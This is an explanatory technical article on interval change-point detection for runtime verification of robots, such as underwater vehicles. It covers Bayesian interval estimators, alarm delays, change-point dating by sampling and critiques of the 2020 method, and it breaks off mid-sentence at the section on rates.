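# Interval change-point detection for verifying robots during operation: the 2020 method of Xingyu Zhao and colleagues

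## Why a working robot's reliability model goes out of date

Interval change-point detection (iCPD) is a statistical method that detects when part of a working system has suddenly become more or less reliable. It also estimates when the change happened and corrects the mathematical model that engineers use to check whether the system meets its requirements. A typical application is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot that surveys the sea without a pilot. Suppose that five minutes into a survey, one of its sensors drops from six readings a second to two. The vehicle and the sensor both keep working, but any calculation that still assumes six readings a second gives the wrong answer about whether the survey will collect enough data.

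Xingyu Zhao, Radu Calinescu and colleagues introduced the method in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) and tried it on simulated data and on a model of such a vehicle. Zhao, Valentin Robu and David Flynn were then at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, and Calinescu and Simos Gerasimou were at the University of York. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, partly through the ORCA Hub (Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets), and the Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded the work.

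### Markov chains and model checking

A Markov chain describes a system as a set of states and the chances of moving between them. It assumes that the next move depends only on the present state. In a discrete-time chain, each move has a probability, and the probabilities of all the moves out of a state add up to 1. In a continuous-time chain, each move has a rate instead. For example, a sensor that reads at a rate of 6 per second takes, on average, a sixth of a second to produce the next reading. Discrete-time chains suit questions such as whether a mission will succeed, and continuous-time chains suit questions about duration or energy.

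Take an invented robot that makes many short inspection missions. Its chain has three states: inspecting, finished and aborted. In each minute of inspecting, the robot finishes with probability 0.10, aborts with probability p, and otherwise keeps going, with probability 0.90 − p. Write s for the probability that the mission ends in success. After one minute the robot has either finished, or aborted, or is back where it began with the same chance s ahead of it, so

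s = 0.10 + (0.90 − p) × s, which gives s = 0.10 / (0.10 + p).

If p is 0.008, then s is 0.926. A requirement that at least 90% of missions succeed holds.

Probabilistic model checking automates this kind of calculation for chains with far too many states to work out by hand. Engineers write the requirement in a formal logic with operators for probability and time ("the probability of eventually reaching the finished state is at least 0.90"), and a program such as PRISM or Storm computes the answer from the chain. Runtime verification here means repeating the computation while the robot works, using probabilities updated from what it has observed. The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of those probabilities.

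### From one number to a range

The figure of 0.008 might come from four aborts in 500 recorded minutes. Two more aborts, which could easily happen by chance, would have raised the estimate to 0.012 and lowered the success probability to 0.893, and the robot would have failed its requirement.

An interval Markov chain replaces the single number with a range. If the engineers can defend only the claim that p lies between 0.004 and 0.015, then s lies between 0.870 and 0.962, with the lowest value of s at the highest value of p because success becomes less likely as p rises. The required 0.90 falls inside the range for s, so nobody yet knows whether the robot meets the requirement, which the single estimate of 0.926 did not show. If the whole range had been above 0.90, the engineers could have accepted the robot with some confidence, provided that the range for p was right.

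When several probabilities are uncertain, the errors compound, and it may no longer be obvious which end of each range is worse. Programs such as PRISM-PSY and FACT handle chains with such ranges and return a range for the property being checked. Zhao and colleagues give two examples of uncertain parameters: a web service whose invocations succeed with a probability between 0.92 and 0.95, and a sensor that takes between 6 and 7.5 readings a second. They warn that using single numbers for such quantities can lead engineers to approve designs that they should reject.

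### Why the estimate lags behind

Ranges account for uncertainty about a fixed quantity. If the quantity changes, a different problem arises from the way the estimates incorporate new data.

Because the next move depends only on the present state, an estimator can treat each state separately and simply count the moves out of it. The usual Bayesian rule then combines a prior estimate, held before the new data came in, with the observed frequency:

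new estimate = n₀/(n₀ + n) × prior estimate + n/(n₀ + n) × observed frequency.

Here n is the number of observed moves out of the state, and n₀ is the prior strength, the number of imaginary observations that the prior estimate is worth. If n₀ is close to zero, the estimate depends almost entirely on the data, and the larger n₀ is, the more data it takes to move the estimate away from the prior. The rule works well as long as the true probability stays constant, since every observation, old or new, is then evidence about the same value.

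The inspection robot starts with a prior estimate of 0.008 for its abort probability, weighted as 500 observations. It works for 1,500 minutes and aborts 12 times, so the estimate stays at 0.008 but now rests on 2,000 observations, including the 500 from the prior. Then a fault raises the true abort probability to 0.05, and the true chance of success falls to 0.667. After another 100 minutes and, on average, five more aborts, the estimate has risen only to 21/2,100, or 0.010. The calculated chance of success is 0.909, still above the required 0.90. It falls below 0.90 about 160 minutes after the fault, by which time the robot has attempted about 24 more missions and aborted eight of them. Even then the estimate is 0.011, less than a quarter of the true value, so anyone who used it to choose a remedy would badly underestimate the fault.

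If an estimate of a is based on N observations, the true value jumps to b, and the alarm threshold t lies between a and b, then the estimate needs on average N × (t − a)/(b − t) further observations to cross the threshold. The delay is proportional to N, so with 20,000 earlier observations instead of 2,000, the robot would need about 1,600 minutes. A long record of good performance therefore makes the estimate slower to change, which is a problem because people are unlikely to be watching for a failure in a component that has worked well for years.

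In *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties*, Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues (2014) simulated a component whose success probability dropped from 0.96 to 0.87. They set an alarm for when the estimate of that probability fell below 0.95. Plain Bayesian updating took 570 seconds, or roughly 5,700 observations, to raise the alarm. When the component recovered, the plain estimate never rose back above 0.95.

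### Earlier answers

The idea of updating such models during operation was about a decade old by 2020. In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation* (2009), Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues proposed keeping a model "alive" after deployment. A Bayesian estimator would update the model using data from the running system, and a predicted violation could trigger a repair or reconfiguration. Their example was a chain of web services.

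Repeating a full model check after every update takes a lot of computation. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011), in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, moved most of this computation to the design stage, where a program derives an expression for each requirement and leaves only numbers to fill in later. The formula 0.10/(0.10 + p) is a small example. Faster re-checking does not correct an out-of-date p, however, and several groups tackled that problem in different ways.

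One way is to look for the change itself, as Epifani, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2010) did for services run by third parties in *Change-point detection for black-box services*. Theirs was the only other work Zhao and colleagues knew of on change-point detection for the parameters of Markov chains, and it covered only discrete time. It used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a probability distribution by drawing thousands of random samples from it, and repeated this for each new data point. That is a lot of computation for a robot with limited power and a steady stream of observations.

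Another way is to give older observations less weight. Calinescu and colleagues divided each observation's weight by a factor α for every second of its age. With α at 1.001, an observation loses half its weight in a little under 12 minutes, and with α at 1.01, in about 70 seconds. In the test described above, the faster setting raised the alarm after 6 seconds but also gave 54 false alarms while the component was working normally. The slower setting took 95 seconds and gave no false alarms. Their adaptive version, which sets α according to how often observations arrive, took 26 seconds, also without false alarms. When observations came only twice a second, however, the adaptive version took 128 seconds, compared with 76 for the slower fixed setting.

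An estimator that discounts older data loses good evidence while the component is stable, so it bases its estimate on fewer effective observations than it could.

In *Lightweight adaptive filtering for efficient learning and updating of probabilistic models*, Filieri, Grunske and Leva (2015) used a filter designed to smooth out noise and still follow real changes quickly, with very little computation. Zhao and colleagues object that this filter, like the plain Bayesian methods, doesn't explicitly model change points and needs a relatively long time to become accurate after a sudden jump. They did not test this objection with a direct comparison, which they considered impossible because the older methods solve a different problem.

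Zhao and colleagues distinguish their method from these earlier ones, from 2009 to 2015, which all return a single number for each parameter. In 2016, Calinescu and others computed ranges using the theory of confidence intervals, but their approach does not use prior knowledge from experts or earlier missions.

### Ranges for robots

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) described a framework that combines Bayesian updating with ranges of values. They presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019. They had in mind robots that inspect oil and gas equipment, maintain offshore wind turbines or monitor nuclear reactors, in settings where people often cannot intervene and a robot's mistake might puncture a pipeline.

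Their example is an underwater vehicle that looks for a panel of valves and turns them. The Markov chain has three layers, with normal operation at the top, unsafe states such as poor visibility in muddy water in the middle, and failures, some catastrophic, at the bottom. Before the mission, a model checker derives an expression for each requirement, and engineers fill in the parameters using expert knowledge, laboratory simulations and earlier missions. During the mission, the vehicle counts its own transitions, updates the parameters and re-evaluates the expressions. If a requirement fails, the vehicle can abort or restart. The check runs separately from the software that plans the vehicle's actions, so it can catch some of the planner's mistakes.

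The framework uses separate estimators for ordinary and catastrophic events. Ordinary events, such as running into muddy water, happen often enough to count, so an interval estimator combines a range of prior beliefs with the observed counts to produce an updated range. Catastrophic failures almost never appear in the data. If one does occur, engineers normally redesign the robot, and the old record no longer applies. The record that does apply therefore contains no failures, and a standard Bayesian estimate based on it can easily be too optimistic.

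For catastrophic failures the framework therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference, a technique from the assessment of safety-critical software. It asks the experts for very little: for example, a confidence θ that a catastrophic failure from a given unsafe state is impossible. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that one statement, and the technique picks the one that gives the worst result. This distribution puts probability θ on a failure probability of zero and the remaining 1 − θ on a single value q. After n exits from the unsafe state without a catastrophe, the expected failure probability is less than (1 − θ)/θ × q(1 − q)ⁿ. That expression is largest when q = 1/(n + 1), which gives the bound

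(1 − θ)/(θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ.

For θ = 0.9 and 1,000 exits without a catastrophe, the formula gives a bound of about 4 in 100,000, and ten times as many exits lower it about tenfold. Reducing θ to 0.5 makes the bound nine times higher. The result therefore depends heavily on the experts' confidence, which they have to justify with other evidence, such as the standard the developers followed in building the system.

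Zhao and colleagues tried the framework on 50 simulated missions, with parameter values based on information from PANDORA, a project that built underwater vehicles of this sort. After 49 missions, the estimated chance of completing the next one was between 0.857 and 0.961, and the estimated chance of a catastrophic failure was between about 8 and 16 in 10,000. The conservative estimate for the one catastrophic parameter was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the value built into the simulation and so an overestimate, as intended.

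All 50 missions used the same underlying transition probabilities, which the paper describes as an ideal case. It also considers what would happen if a large body of muddy water moved one of them from 0.3 to 0.8. The new data would then contradict the prior range, and the bounds on the estimate would keep moving apart during the mission. This widening is a useful warning, but it leaves the vehicle with a vaguer estimate, no estimate of when the change happened, and outdated observations that still affect every later result. Zhao and colleagues knew of no method that could date a sudden change in a parameter of an interval Markov chain and supply a new prior interval for the estimator to start from. In 2020 they set out to build one that needed little enough computation to run during a mission.

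## Estimating an interval and noticing a change

The alarm in iCPD depends on the interval estimator, the Bayesian rule that Zhao and colleagues had already used for ordinary events in their robot framework. The rule comes from general statistics, where Walter and Augustin (2009) designed it in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* to give less precise estimates when the data contradict prior beliefs. iCPD treats that loss of precision as a sign of a change.

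### The interval estimator

The ordinary Bayesian rule combines one prior estimate, one prior strength and the observed frequency. The interval estimator takes a range for the prior estimate, from l to u, and a range for the prior strength, from m to M. It returns the lowest and highest results the ordinary rule can give across those ranges.

Suppose that the system has left a state n times and that k of those moves, the hits, went to the state of interest. As long as the observed frequency k/n lies between l and u, the new interval runs from

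lower end = (M × l + k)/(M + n) to upper end = (M × u + k)/(M + n).

Both ends of the interval use the larger prior strength, M. The lower end starts from the prior estimate l, and the data raise it least when the prior is strongest. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the upper end.

If k/n rises above u, the data raise both ends of the interval, and the weakest prior now gives the highest result. The upper end becomes (m × u + k)/(m + n), while the formula for the lower end stays the same. If k/n falls below l, only the formula for the lower end changes, to (m × l + k)/(m + n). The estimator works the same way for the rates in a continuous-time chain, but with a different family of prior distributions.

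In scenario A, one of the simulations in the 2020 paper, the prior interval is [0.2, 0.4] and the prior strength is [10, 300]. The true probability is 0.3 until observation 500 and 0.7 afterwards. The first 500 observations contain 150 hits on average, and for that count the estimator gives an interval from 210/800 to 270/800, or about [0.263, 0.338]. This interval contains the true value and is less than half as wide as the prior interval.

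After another 1,000 observations at 0.7, there are on average 850 hits in 1,500 observations. Without change detection, the interval is then about [0.506, 0.566]. This is narrow but excludes 0.7, the true value for the last two thirds of the record.

### Why the width matters

If an estimator has a range of prior estimates but only one prior strength, the width of its interval does not show whether the data conflict with those estimates. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, illustrates this with an unknown average expected to lie between 3 and 4 and a prior strength of 5. Ten observations shrink the interval to a width of one third whether their mean is 4 or 8, although 8 is far outside the expected range. With a prior strength of 1 to 25, the interval runs from 3.29 to 4 when the observations have a mean of 4, and from 4.43 to 7.64 when they have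 a mean of 8.

Prior-data conflict means that the observed frequency falls outside the prior interval. Write Δ for the distance from k/n to the nearer end of that interval, with Δ equal to zero when k/n is inside. Subtracting the lower end of the new interval from the upper end then gives

width = M(u − l)/(M + n) + Δ × n(M − m)/((M + n)(m + n)).

The part before the plus sign shrinks with every observation, whatever the observation is. The part after it, the conflict term, is zero unless there is prior-data conflict. The width can therefore increase only when there is such a conflict, and Zhao and colleagues run their full change-point analysis when it does.

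Checking for the trigger takes constant time per observation, however long the record gets, because the program only updates two running counts, k and n, and does the same few additions, multiplications and divisions. It can postpone the full analysis, which takes far more computation, until the trigger fires.

The interval often widens only slightly. In scenario A, with average counts, the width falls to 0.062 at observation 667, when the conflict begins. It climbs to about 0.069 near observation 900 and then falls again, even though the estimate is still far from 0.7. If the true value had risen only to 0.5, the width would on average have kept falling, because the shrinking part would have fallen faster than the conflict term grew. Individual hits would still have briefly increased it. The trigger therefore has to respond to single-step increases or to Δ itself, because a program that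 waited for sustained widening could miss the change.

The conflict term also eventually shrinks as observations accumulate. Walter shows that, for a given Δ, it is largest when n equals the square root of m × M, which is about 55 observations for a strength of [10, 300]. It adds 0.69 × Δ to the width at that point, 0.36 × Δ after 500 observations, and 0.05 × Δ after 5,000.

### How long the alarm takes

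The time to an alarm follows from the definition of conflict. Suppose that a component has made x observations at probability a, and that the probability then jumps to b, above the upper end u of the prior interval. After d more observations, the average frequency is (ax + bd)/(x + d). This passes u when

d = x(u − a)/(b − u).

For a drop below the lower end, the delay is x(a − l)/(l − b). This has the same form as the delay of the plain Bayesian estimate, with the end of the prior interval as the alarm threshold. The prior strength does not appear because whether k/n is outside the interval depends only on the real observations.

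Zhao and colleagues tested the method on nine artificial scenarios, based on patterns of change that other researchers had used. For each, they chose the true probabilities and the time of the change, generated a random sequence of hits and misses, and gave the program the sequence in order, without the true values. All nine used scenario A's prior interval and strength. In the table, the calculated alarms are averages derived from the conflict condition, and the reported alarms are the trigger points Zhao and colleagues found.

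| Scenario | True probability | Change at observation | Calculated alarm | Reported alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, big step | 0.3 to 0.7 | 500 | 667 | 690 |
| B, medium step | 0.3 to 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 976 |
| C, small step | 0.3 to 0.4 | 500 | none | none |
| D, normal recovery | 0.3 to 0.7 and back | 500 and 900 | 667 for the first change | 623 and 1,358 |
| E, quick recovery | 0.3 to 0.7 and back | 500 and 600 | none | none |
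| F, steep ramp | 0.3 rising to 0.7 | 500 to 600 | 733 | 750 |
| G, gradual ramp | 0.3 rising to 0.7 | 500 to 900 | 933 | 1,003 |
| H, early big step | 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 | 133 | 131 |
| I, fixed | 0.3 throughout | no change | none | none |

The agreement is good, though in scenario B it is partly luck. Random variation in the number of hits gives the alarm time a standard deviation of about 40 observations in A, 18 in H and 150 in B, so a second run of B could easily have triggered the alarm at 850 or 1,150 observations. Zhao and colleagues ran similar scenarios for the rates of continuous-time chains and report very similar results.

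In scenario D the program took 123 observations to detect the fault and 458 to detect the recovery. By then the estimator was using a new prior interval, which the program had calculated after the first alarm. The formula gives a delay of 458 if the lower end of that interval was about 0.49.

The program missed both C and E. In E the probability stays at 0.7 for only 100 observations, and the overall frequency gets no higher than about 0.37 before the component recovers. In C the new probability of 0.4 is exactly the upper end of the prior interval, so the overall frequency approaches the limit but would cross it only by chance. The probability of such a crossing doesn't reach one half until roughly 23,000 further observations have been made.

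### What the delay depends on

The delay is proportional to x, the number of observations before the change. If the step in scenario A had come after 50,000 observations instead of 500, the alarm would have come about 16,700 observations after the step. iCPD was meant to fix the slow response of Bayesian estimates after a long stable period, but its trigger is slow for the same reason. The method can discard the outdated observations after the alarm, but until then they count as much as the new ones.

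Standard change detectors do not behave in this way. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review the best-known of them, CUSUM. For each observation, CUSUM takes the logarithm of how much more likely that observation would be after the change than before it, and adds this to a running total. Whenever the total falls below zero it restarts from zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold. Good performance in the distant past therefore earns no credit. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately

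log(average time between false alarms)/D,

where D measures how different the distributions before and after the change are. For a step from 0.3 to 0.7, with one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average, the formula gives a delay of about 27 observations, however long the component has been in service. The iCPD trigger needs 167 in scenario A.

The comparison favours CUSUM, which in its basic form must be given both probabilities in advance. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, removed that requirement for sequences of hits and misses. Their detector splits the record at every possible change point and tests whether hits are more common after the split than before it. They found that it performed comparably to CUSUM with both probabilities known. Neither detector produces the new prior interval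 that iCPD needs for its next step, but either could in principle trigger the analysis. Zhao and colleagues did not compare iCPD directly with other change-point methods, although they could have compared delays and false alarms for the alarm alone.

If the new value lies inside the prior interval, the method may never raise an alarm, which is worse than raising one late. For example, suppose the prior interval is [0.2, 0.4] and the probability of the event jumps from 0.25 to 0.39 after 500 observations. The event becomes over 50% more likely, but the probability that the jump ever causes a conflict is well under 1%.

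Whether such a change matters depends on the requirement. The invented inspection robot had a prior interval of 0.004 to 0.015 for its chance of aborting in any minute, and it needed at least 90% of its missions to succeed. If that interval has a strength of [100, 500] and the robot works for 2,000 minutes with a true abort probability of 0.005, the estimated success probability is between 0.935 and 0.954, so the robot passes. If the abort probability then rises to 0.014, the true success probability drops to 0.877, below the requirement, but the frequency of aborts will on average stay within the prior interval. The lower end of the estimated range does fall, but it takes about 3,560 minutes, or two and a half days of continuous work, to reach 0.90. A wide prior interval accurately expresses ignorance, but it also makes the trigger insensitive.

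### Making the trigger more sensitive

Zhao and colleagues tried two adjustments on the scenarios where the program had missed the change. For scenario C they added a sliding window that keeps only the latest 500 observations, and the alarm then came at observation 924. The window still held 76 observations from before the change, which put its expected frequency at 0.385, so a modest run of extra hits must have pushed the observed frequency over 0.4. Such runs are common in a window of this size, but in the full record the older observations would have diluted them.

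Once the window holds its full w observations, the delay also no longer depends on the length of service. For a step from a to b, the average delay is w(u − a)/(b − a). In scenario A this is 125 observations, whether the step comes after 500 observations or after 50,000. However, the window makes the estimate less precise when nothing is changing. With a window of 500 observations, the interval's width cannot fall below 0.075, while 5,000 observations without a window would reduce it to 0.011.

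For scenario E, Zhao and colleagues narrowed the prior interval to [0.25, 0.35] and reduced its strength to [5, 150]. According to the delay formula, a jump from 0.3 to 0.7 should now cause a conflict after about 71 observations, within the 100 that the fault lasts. The program detected the fault but missed the recovery. Zhao and colleagues attribute the miss to the wide new prior interval that the program had calculated from so few observations.

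They then ran the program with both a window and the narrower priors on scenario I, where nothing changes, and it raised four false alarms. If the window again held 500 observations, the frequency would fall outside [0.25, 0.35] by chance a little over 1% of the time once the window was full, and more often while it was filling. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimated interval almost always contained the true value, so the false alarms did little harm to the estimates. However, each false alarm still starts a full analysis, and a controller that treats alarms as faults might switch off a working sensor.

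Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, limited the weight of old data in another way. They applied the same interval estimator to systems in which an agent chooses among actions, and they capped the strength of the prior. Their program processes observations in batches and uses each new interval as the prior for the next batch. It therefore compares new data with the current interval, and a long history cannot strengthen the prior beyond the cap. In one test they swapped the transition probabilities of a 30-state chain after between 100 and 100,000 runs. Of the methods they compared, only the capped estimator found the best choice of actions both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps. However, a cap also makes the estimates converge more slowly while the system is stable, and it does not identify when the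 change took place.

### False alarms

Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, criticised the estimator because conflict begins abruptly when the frequency leaves the prior interval, however few observations there are. After one observation the frequency is either 0 or 1, and both are outside [0.2, 0.4]. If applied strictly, the trigger would therefore raise an alarm at the first observation in every scenario. None of the reported trigger points comes that early, so the program presumably ignores the start of the record in some way.

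With a true probability of 0.3, the chance that the frequency lies outside [0.2, 0.4] is about 9% at observation 50, 2% at observation 100 and one in a million at observation 500. The trigger becomes less prone to false alarms over time, for the same reason that it becomes slower to detect real changes. Walter mentions the possible remedy of counting Δ as conflict only when it exceeds a small positive threshold, although he prefers a threshold of zero. A threshold that started high and fell as observations accumulated would reduce the early false alarms but not the later delays.

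Engineers usually judge a change detector by its average delay and the average time between false alarms. Ross and colleagues stress that the time between false alarms should have a known lower bound, because otherwise nobody can tell how seriously to take an alarm. To set their detector's thresholds, they simulated a million sequences of 2,000 observations each. They aimed for an average of at least 500 observations between false alarms, and in their tests the average ranged from 500 to about 1,040, depending on the true probability.

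Zhao and colleagues report one run of iCPD per scenario, which gives neither an average delay nor a false-alarm rate. They take the absence of an alarm in scenario I as evidence that false positives do not affect the method. In that one sequence, the true probability is in the middle of the prior interval, where a false alarm is least likely. If the probability were constant at 0.38, which is still inside the interval, the chance of a conflict at observation 800 alone would be about 11%.

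## Dating the change and correcting the estimate

In scenario A the alarm comes at observation 690, 190 observations after the probability of a hit jumped from 0.3 to 0.7. The alarm shows only that the record no longer fits the prior interval. To date the change, iCPD searches the record for the points where a single split, with one constant probability before it and another after it, would best explain the hits and misses.

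### Three unknowns reduced to one

Suppose that the record holds n observations and that the probability changed from a to b after observation x. Write N for the number of hits up to x and M for the number after it. The probability of the exact sequence observed is then

a^N × (1 − a)^(x − N) × b^M × (1 − b)^(n − x − M).

Because a, b and x are all unknown, a full Bayesian analysis would need a joint prior distribution for them, which experts find hard to supply. Such an analysis usually uses Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the current values of the others. This takes more computation than Zhao and colleagues wanted.

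Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem to one unknown, the change point x. For each possible x, they replace a with the observed frequency before the split, N/x, and b with the frequency after it, M/(n − x). These values make the observed sequence most probable for that x. Their justification for these substitutions is that the observations before the change agree with the prior interval, so their frequency is a reasonable estimate of a, while nobody has prior knowledge of b. They also assume that every x from 1 to n is equally likely in advance, so the probability of each change point is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all n.

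In the sequence 0010011101, a split after the fifth observation leaves one hit in five before it and four in five after it, which gives a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.8⁴ × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.0067. A split after the second leaves no hits in the first two observations and five in the remaining eight, which gives 1 × 0.625⁵ × 0.375³, or 0.0050. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all ten, 0.0249, gives a change after the fifth observation about 27% of the probability and one after the second about 20%. No other position gets as much as 10%.

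The split after the second observation does so well partly because of the shortcut. Two misses in a row give an estimate of zero for a, and if a really were zero, two misses would be certain. The alternative is to average the likelihood over all possible values of a and b. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, the average has an exact formula,

N!(x − N)!/(x + 1)! × M!(n − x − M)!/(n − x + 1)!,

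and the two percentages fall to 23% and 14%. Loredo (2010), an astronomer, explains the difference in general terms: plugging in best-fit values ignores the uncertainty in those values, so averaging typically gives a wider result. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, add that in well-behaved models the two approaches agree for large samples but can differ elsewhere. In scenario A, with hundreds of observations on each side of the change, the choice hardly matters. It matters more in scenario H, where only 31 observations separate the change from the alarm.

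The prior for x can also make very short segments less likely, as it does in Fearnhead's *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems* (2006). Combined with the plug-in likelihood, Fearnhead's prior would give a probability of 43% to the split after the fifth observation and 14% to the one after the second.

A split after the last observation means that nothing changed within the record. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 1/n, or about 0.14% in scenario A, so the analysis practically assumes that the alarm was right. When Zhao and colleagues forced the analysis to run in scenario I, where nothing changes, the distribution for x was nearly uniform, which they rightly took to mean high uncertainty. But the program estimates the change point by taking an average, and the average of a uniform distribution is the middle of the record. So a false alarm can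 produce a date that looks definite to anyone who doesn't check how widely the probability is spread.

### Sampling and the new prior

The program uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, instead of adding up the n likelihoods. The algorithm starts at some value of x and repeatedly proposes a move to another. If the new value has a higher likelihood, the algorithm accepts the move. If not, it accepts with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the current one, and otherwise keeps the current value. This rule applies when a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. In the ten-observation example, the algorithm would accept a move from 5 to 2 about 75% of the time. After enough steps, the time spent at each value is proportional to its probability.

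The program estimates the change point by averaging the sampled change points. It also computes the frequency of hits after each sampled point, and the lowest and highest of these frequencies become the new prior interval. The new prior strength runs from the number of observations after the latest sampled change point to the number after the earliest. Zhao and colleagues allow for removing outliers first but give no rule for doing so.

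In scenario A, the estimated change point is 504, against a true value of 500. The new prior strength is [165, 322] and the new prior interval is [0.508, 0.740], which contains the true probability of 0.7. The program then reruns the interval estimator from the estimated change point to the alarm, starting from the new prior. This retrospective correction replaces the outdated estimates for the period between the change and its detection, so engineers can work out how much harm the change has already done.

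### How accurate the dates are

| Scenario | True change | Estimated change | Sampling steps | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, big step | 500 | 504 | 5,000 | 445 |
| B, medium step | 500 | 492 | 5,000 | 414 |
| D, fault | 500 | 499 | 5,000 | 392 |
| D, recovery | 900 | 896 | 10,000 | 810 |
| F, steep ramp | 500 to 600 | 544 | 10,000 | 790 |
| G, gradual ramp | 500 to 900 | 651 | 10,000 | 862 |
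| H, early big step | 100 | 93 | 5,000 | 402 |

With the narrower prior, the program detected the short fault in scenario E and dated its start to observation 498, two observations before the true start at 500.

For sudden changes, the estimated dates are off by at most eight observations. Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy as the error divided by the true change point, and in scenarios A and B this ratio stayed below 0.02 once the sampler had run for 2,000 steps. The same error gives a smaller ratio when the change comes later. The error of seven observations in scenario H is 7% of the true value, but it would be 0.14% for a change at observation 5,000.

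How precisely a step can be dated depends mainly on its size. Under a standard large-sample approximation, the typical error for a step from probability a to b is about 4.4 × p(1 − p)/(b − a)² observations, where p lies between a and b, as long as there is plenty of data on both sides of the change. This gives about 6 observations for a step from 0.3 to 0.7 and about 25 for a step from 0.3 to 0.5. The error of eight in scenario B was therefore rather lucky, and a new random sequence could easily have given an error of 30. Drawing more samples from the calculated distribution would not help, because it brings the estimate closer to that distribution's average, which is some way from the true change point.

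The approximation does not depend on the length of the record. *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Markov chains with several changes, finding that the dating error need not grow with the length of the record if the number of changes stays bounded. So a long history delays the alarm in iCPD but need not make the estimated date less accurate.

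The ramps break the assumption of a single step. With average counts, one step fits best at about observation 548 in F and 672 in G, so the reported dates of 544 and 651 are roughly what the model should produce. But in G the component had begun to change 151 observations before the estimated date. Much of the ramp also falls after that date, so the later observations average about 0.61, although the true probability had reached 0.7 by the alarm. For a component that wears out gradually, iCPD would therefore underestimate both how long the problem had lasted and how bad it had become. Zhao and colleagues note that ramps are not sudden changes and leave a better treatment of them to future work.

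### Computing cost, and whether sampling is needed

Each analysis took less than a second on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Intel i7 processor. The time grew in proportion to the number of sampling steps and passed one second only above 13,000 steps. It hardly depended on the length of the record. The analysis took 402 milliseconds for the 131 observations in H and 414 milliseconds for the 976 in B. A robot's onboard computer may well be slower, but it would run this analysis only after an alarm.

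Transition probabilities don't require sampling. Metropolis-Hastings is useful when a distribution has too many possible values to add up, and here there are only n. In scenario A, an exact calculation needs 690 evaluations of the likelihood, whereas the sampler made 5,000 proposals. If each evaluation took the same time, the exact calculation would take about 60 milliseconds instead of 445. With more than 5,000 observations, the sampler would need fewer evaluations, but a single pass through the record would still be quick, and the exact answer has no sampling error.

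Exact methods also remove the need to judge whether a sampler has run long enough. Fearnhead describes a well-known sampling analysis of coal-mining disasters that stopped too early, and a later analysis corrected it by using 25 times as many steps. Scenario A shows signs of a similar problem. The new prior strength of [165, 322] implies that the sampled change points ranged from 525 back to 368. With average counts, a change after observation 368 is roughly a hundred billion times less probable than one after 500, so a sampler that had converged would almost never visit it. Most likely, the program kept values from the start of the run, before the sampler had reached the right region.

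A few stray values hardly affect the date, which is an average, but they strongly affect the new prior, which depends on the extremes. Without the stray values, the sampled change points would have run from about 475 to 525, and the lower end of the new prior interval would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.508.

Even if the sampler works perfectly, the new intervals get wider the longer it runs, because every possible change point has some probability and a longer run eventually visits more of the unlikely ones. Two engineers with the same data could therefore get different priors by running the sampler for different numbers of steps. Taking the central 95% of the exact distribution would avoid this.

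The program may also count its samples incorrectly. Metropolis-Hastings counts the current value again when it rejects a proposal. Zhao and colleagues report 1,733 accepted samples out of 5,000 steps in scenario A, and their notation suggests that they averaged only the accepted ones. That would flatten the distribution. In the ten-observation example, if every other position were equally likely to be proposed, the splits after the second and fifth observations would each have a probability of 13%, instead of 20% and 27%. The date would change little in scenario A, where the distribution is narrow and roughly symmetrical.

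### Using the same data twice

The new prior interval contains the frequencies that result from the different sampled change points. It therefore reflects uncertainty about when the change happened, but not the error from estimating each frequency with limited data. If every sampled change point were the same, the interval would shrink to a single number, even if only ten observations had followed the change.

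Scenario B shows how much this can matter. The new prior interval is [0.492, 0.527], which is 0.035 wide and contains the true value of 0.5. But only 484 observations fall between the estimated change and the alarm, so the observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.023, and a conventional 95% range would be about 0.09 wide. An interval of the reported width, centred on the observed frequency, would contain the true probability in only about 56% of repeated experiments. The interval estimator has no guaranteed success rate, but Zhao and colleagues judge their intervals by whether they contain the true value.

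The retrospective correction then narrows the interval further. The program builds the new prior from the observations after the change, then updates that prior with the same observations as if they were new evidence. With average counts, this second use narrows the interval in scenario A from [0.508, 0.740] to about [0.58, 0.73], cutting its width by more than a third. In scenario B, it would roughly halve the width.

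Statisticians disagree about how far data may inform a prior. *Can you use data to choose your prior?* (2023) argues that procedures that seem to do this are better understood as fitting a more complex model. Such a model would have to account for the shared data, which iCPD does not do. One fix would be to calculate a range for b that allows for both the uncertain date and the sampling error, and use it as the prior only for observations made after the alarm.

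An interval that is too narrow can also cause a false alarm, because the trigger compares later frequencies with it. If 484 fresh observations followed at a constant probability of 0.5, their frequency would fall outside [0.492, 0.527] about 48% of the time. The program could then report a second change even though the probability had stayed the same.

### The formula for rates

For a continuous-time chain, x is a time, N and M count events, and w is the length of the record. Equation 8 in the paper gives the likelihood as

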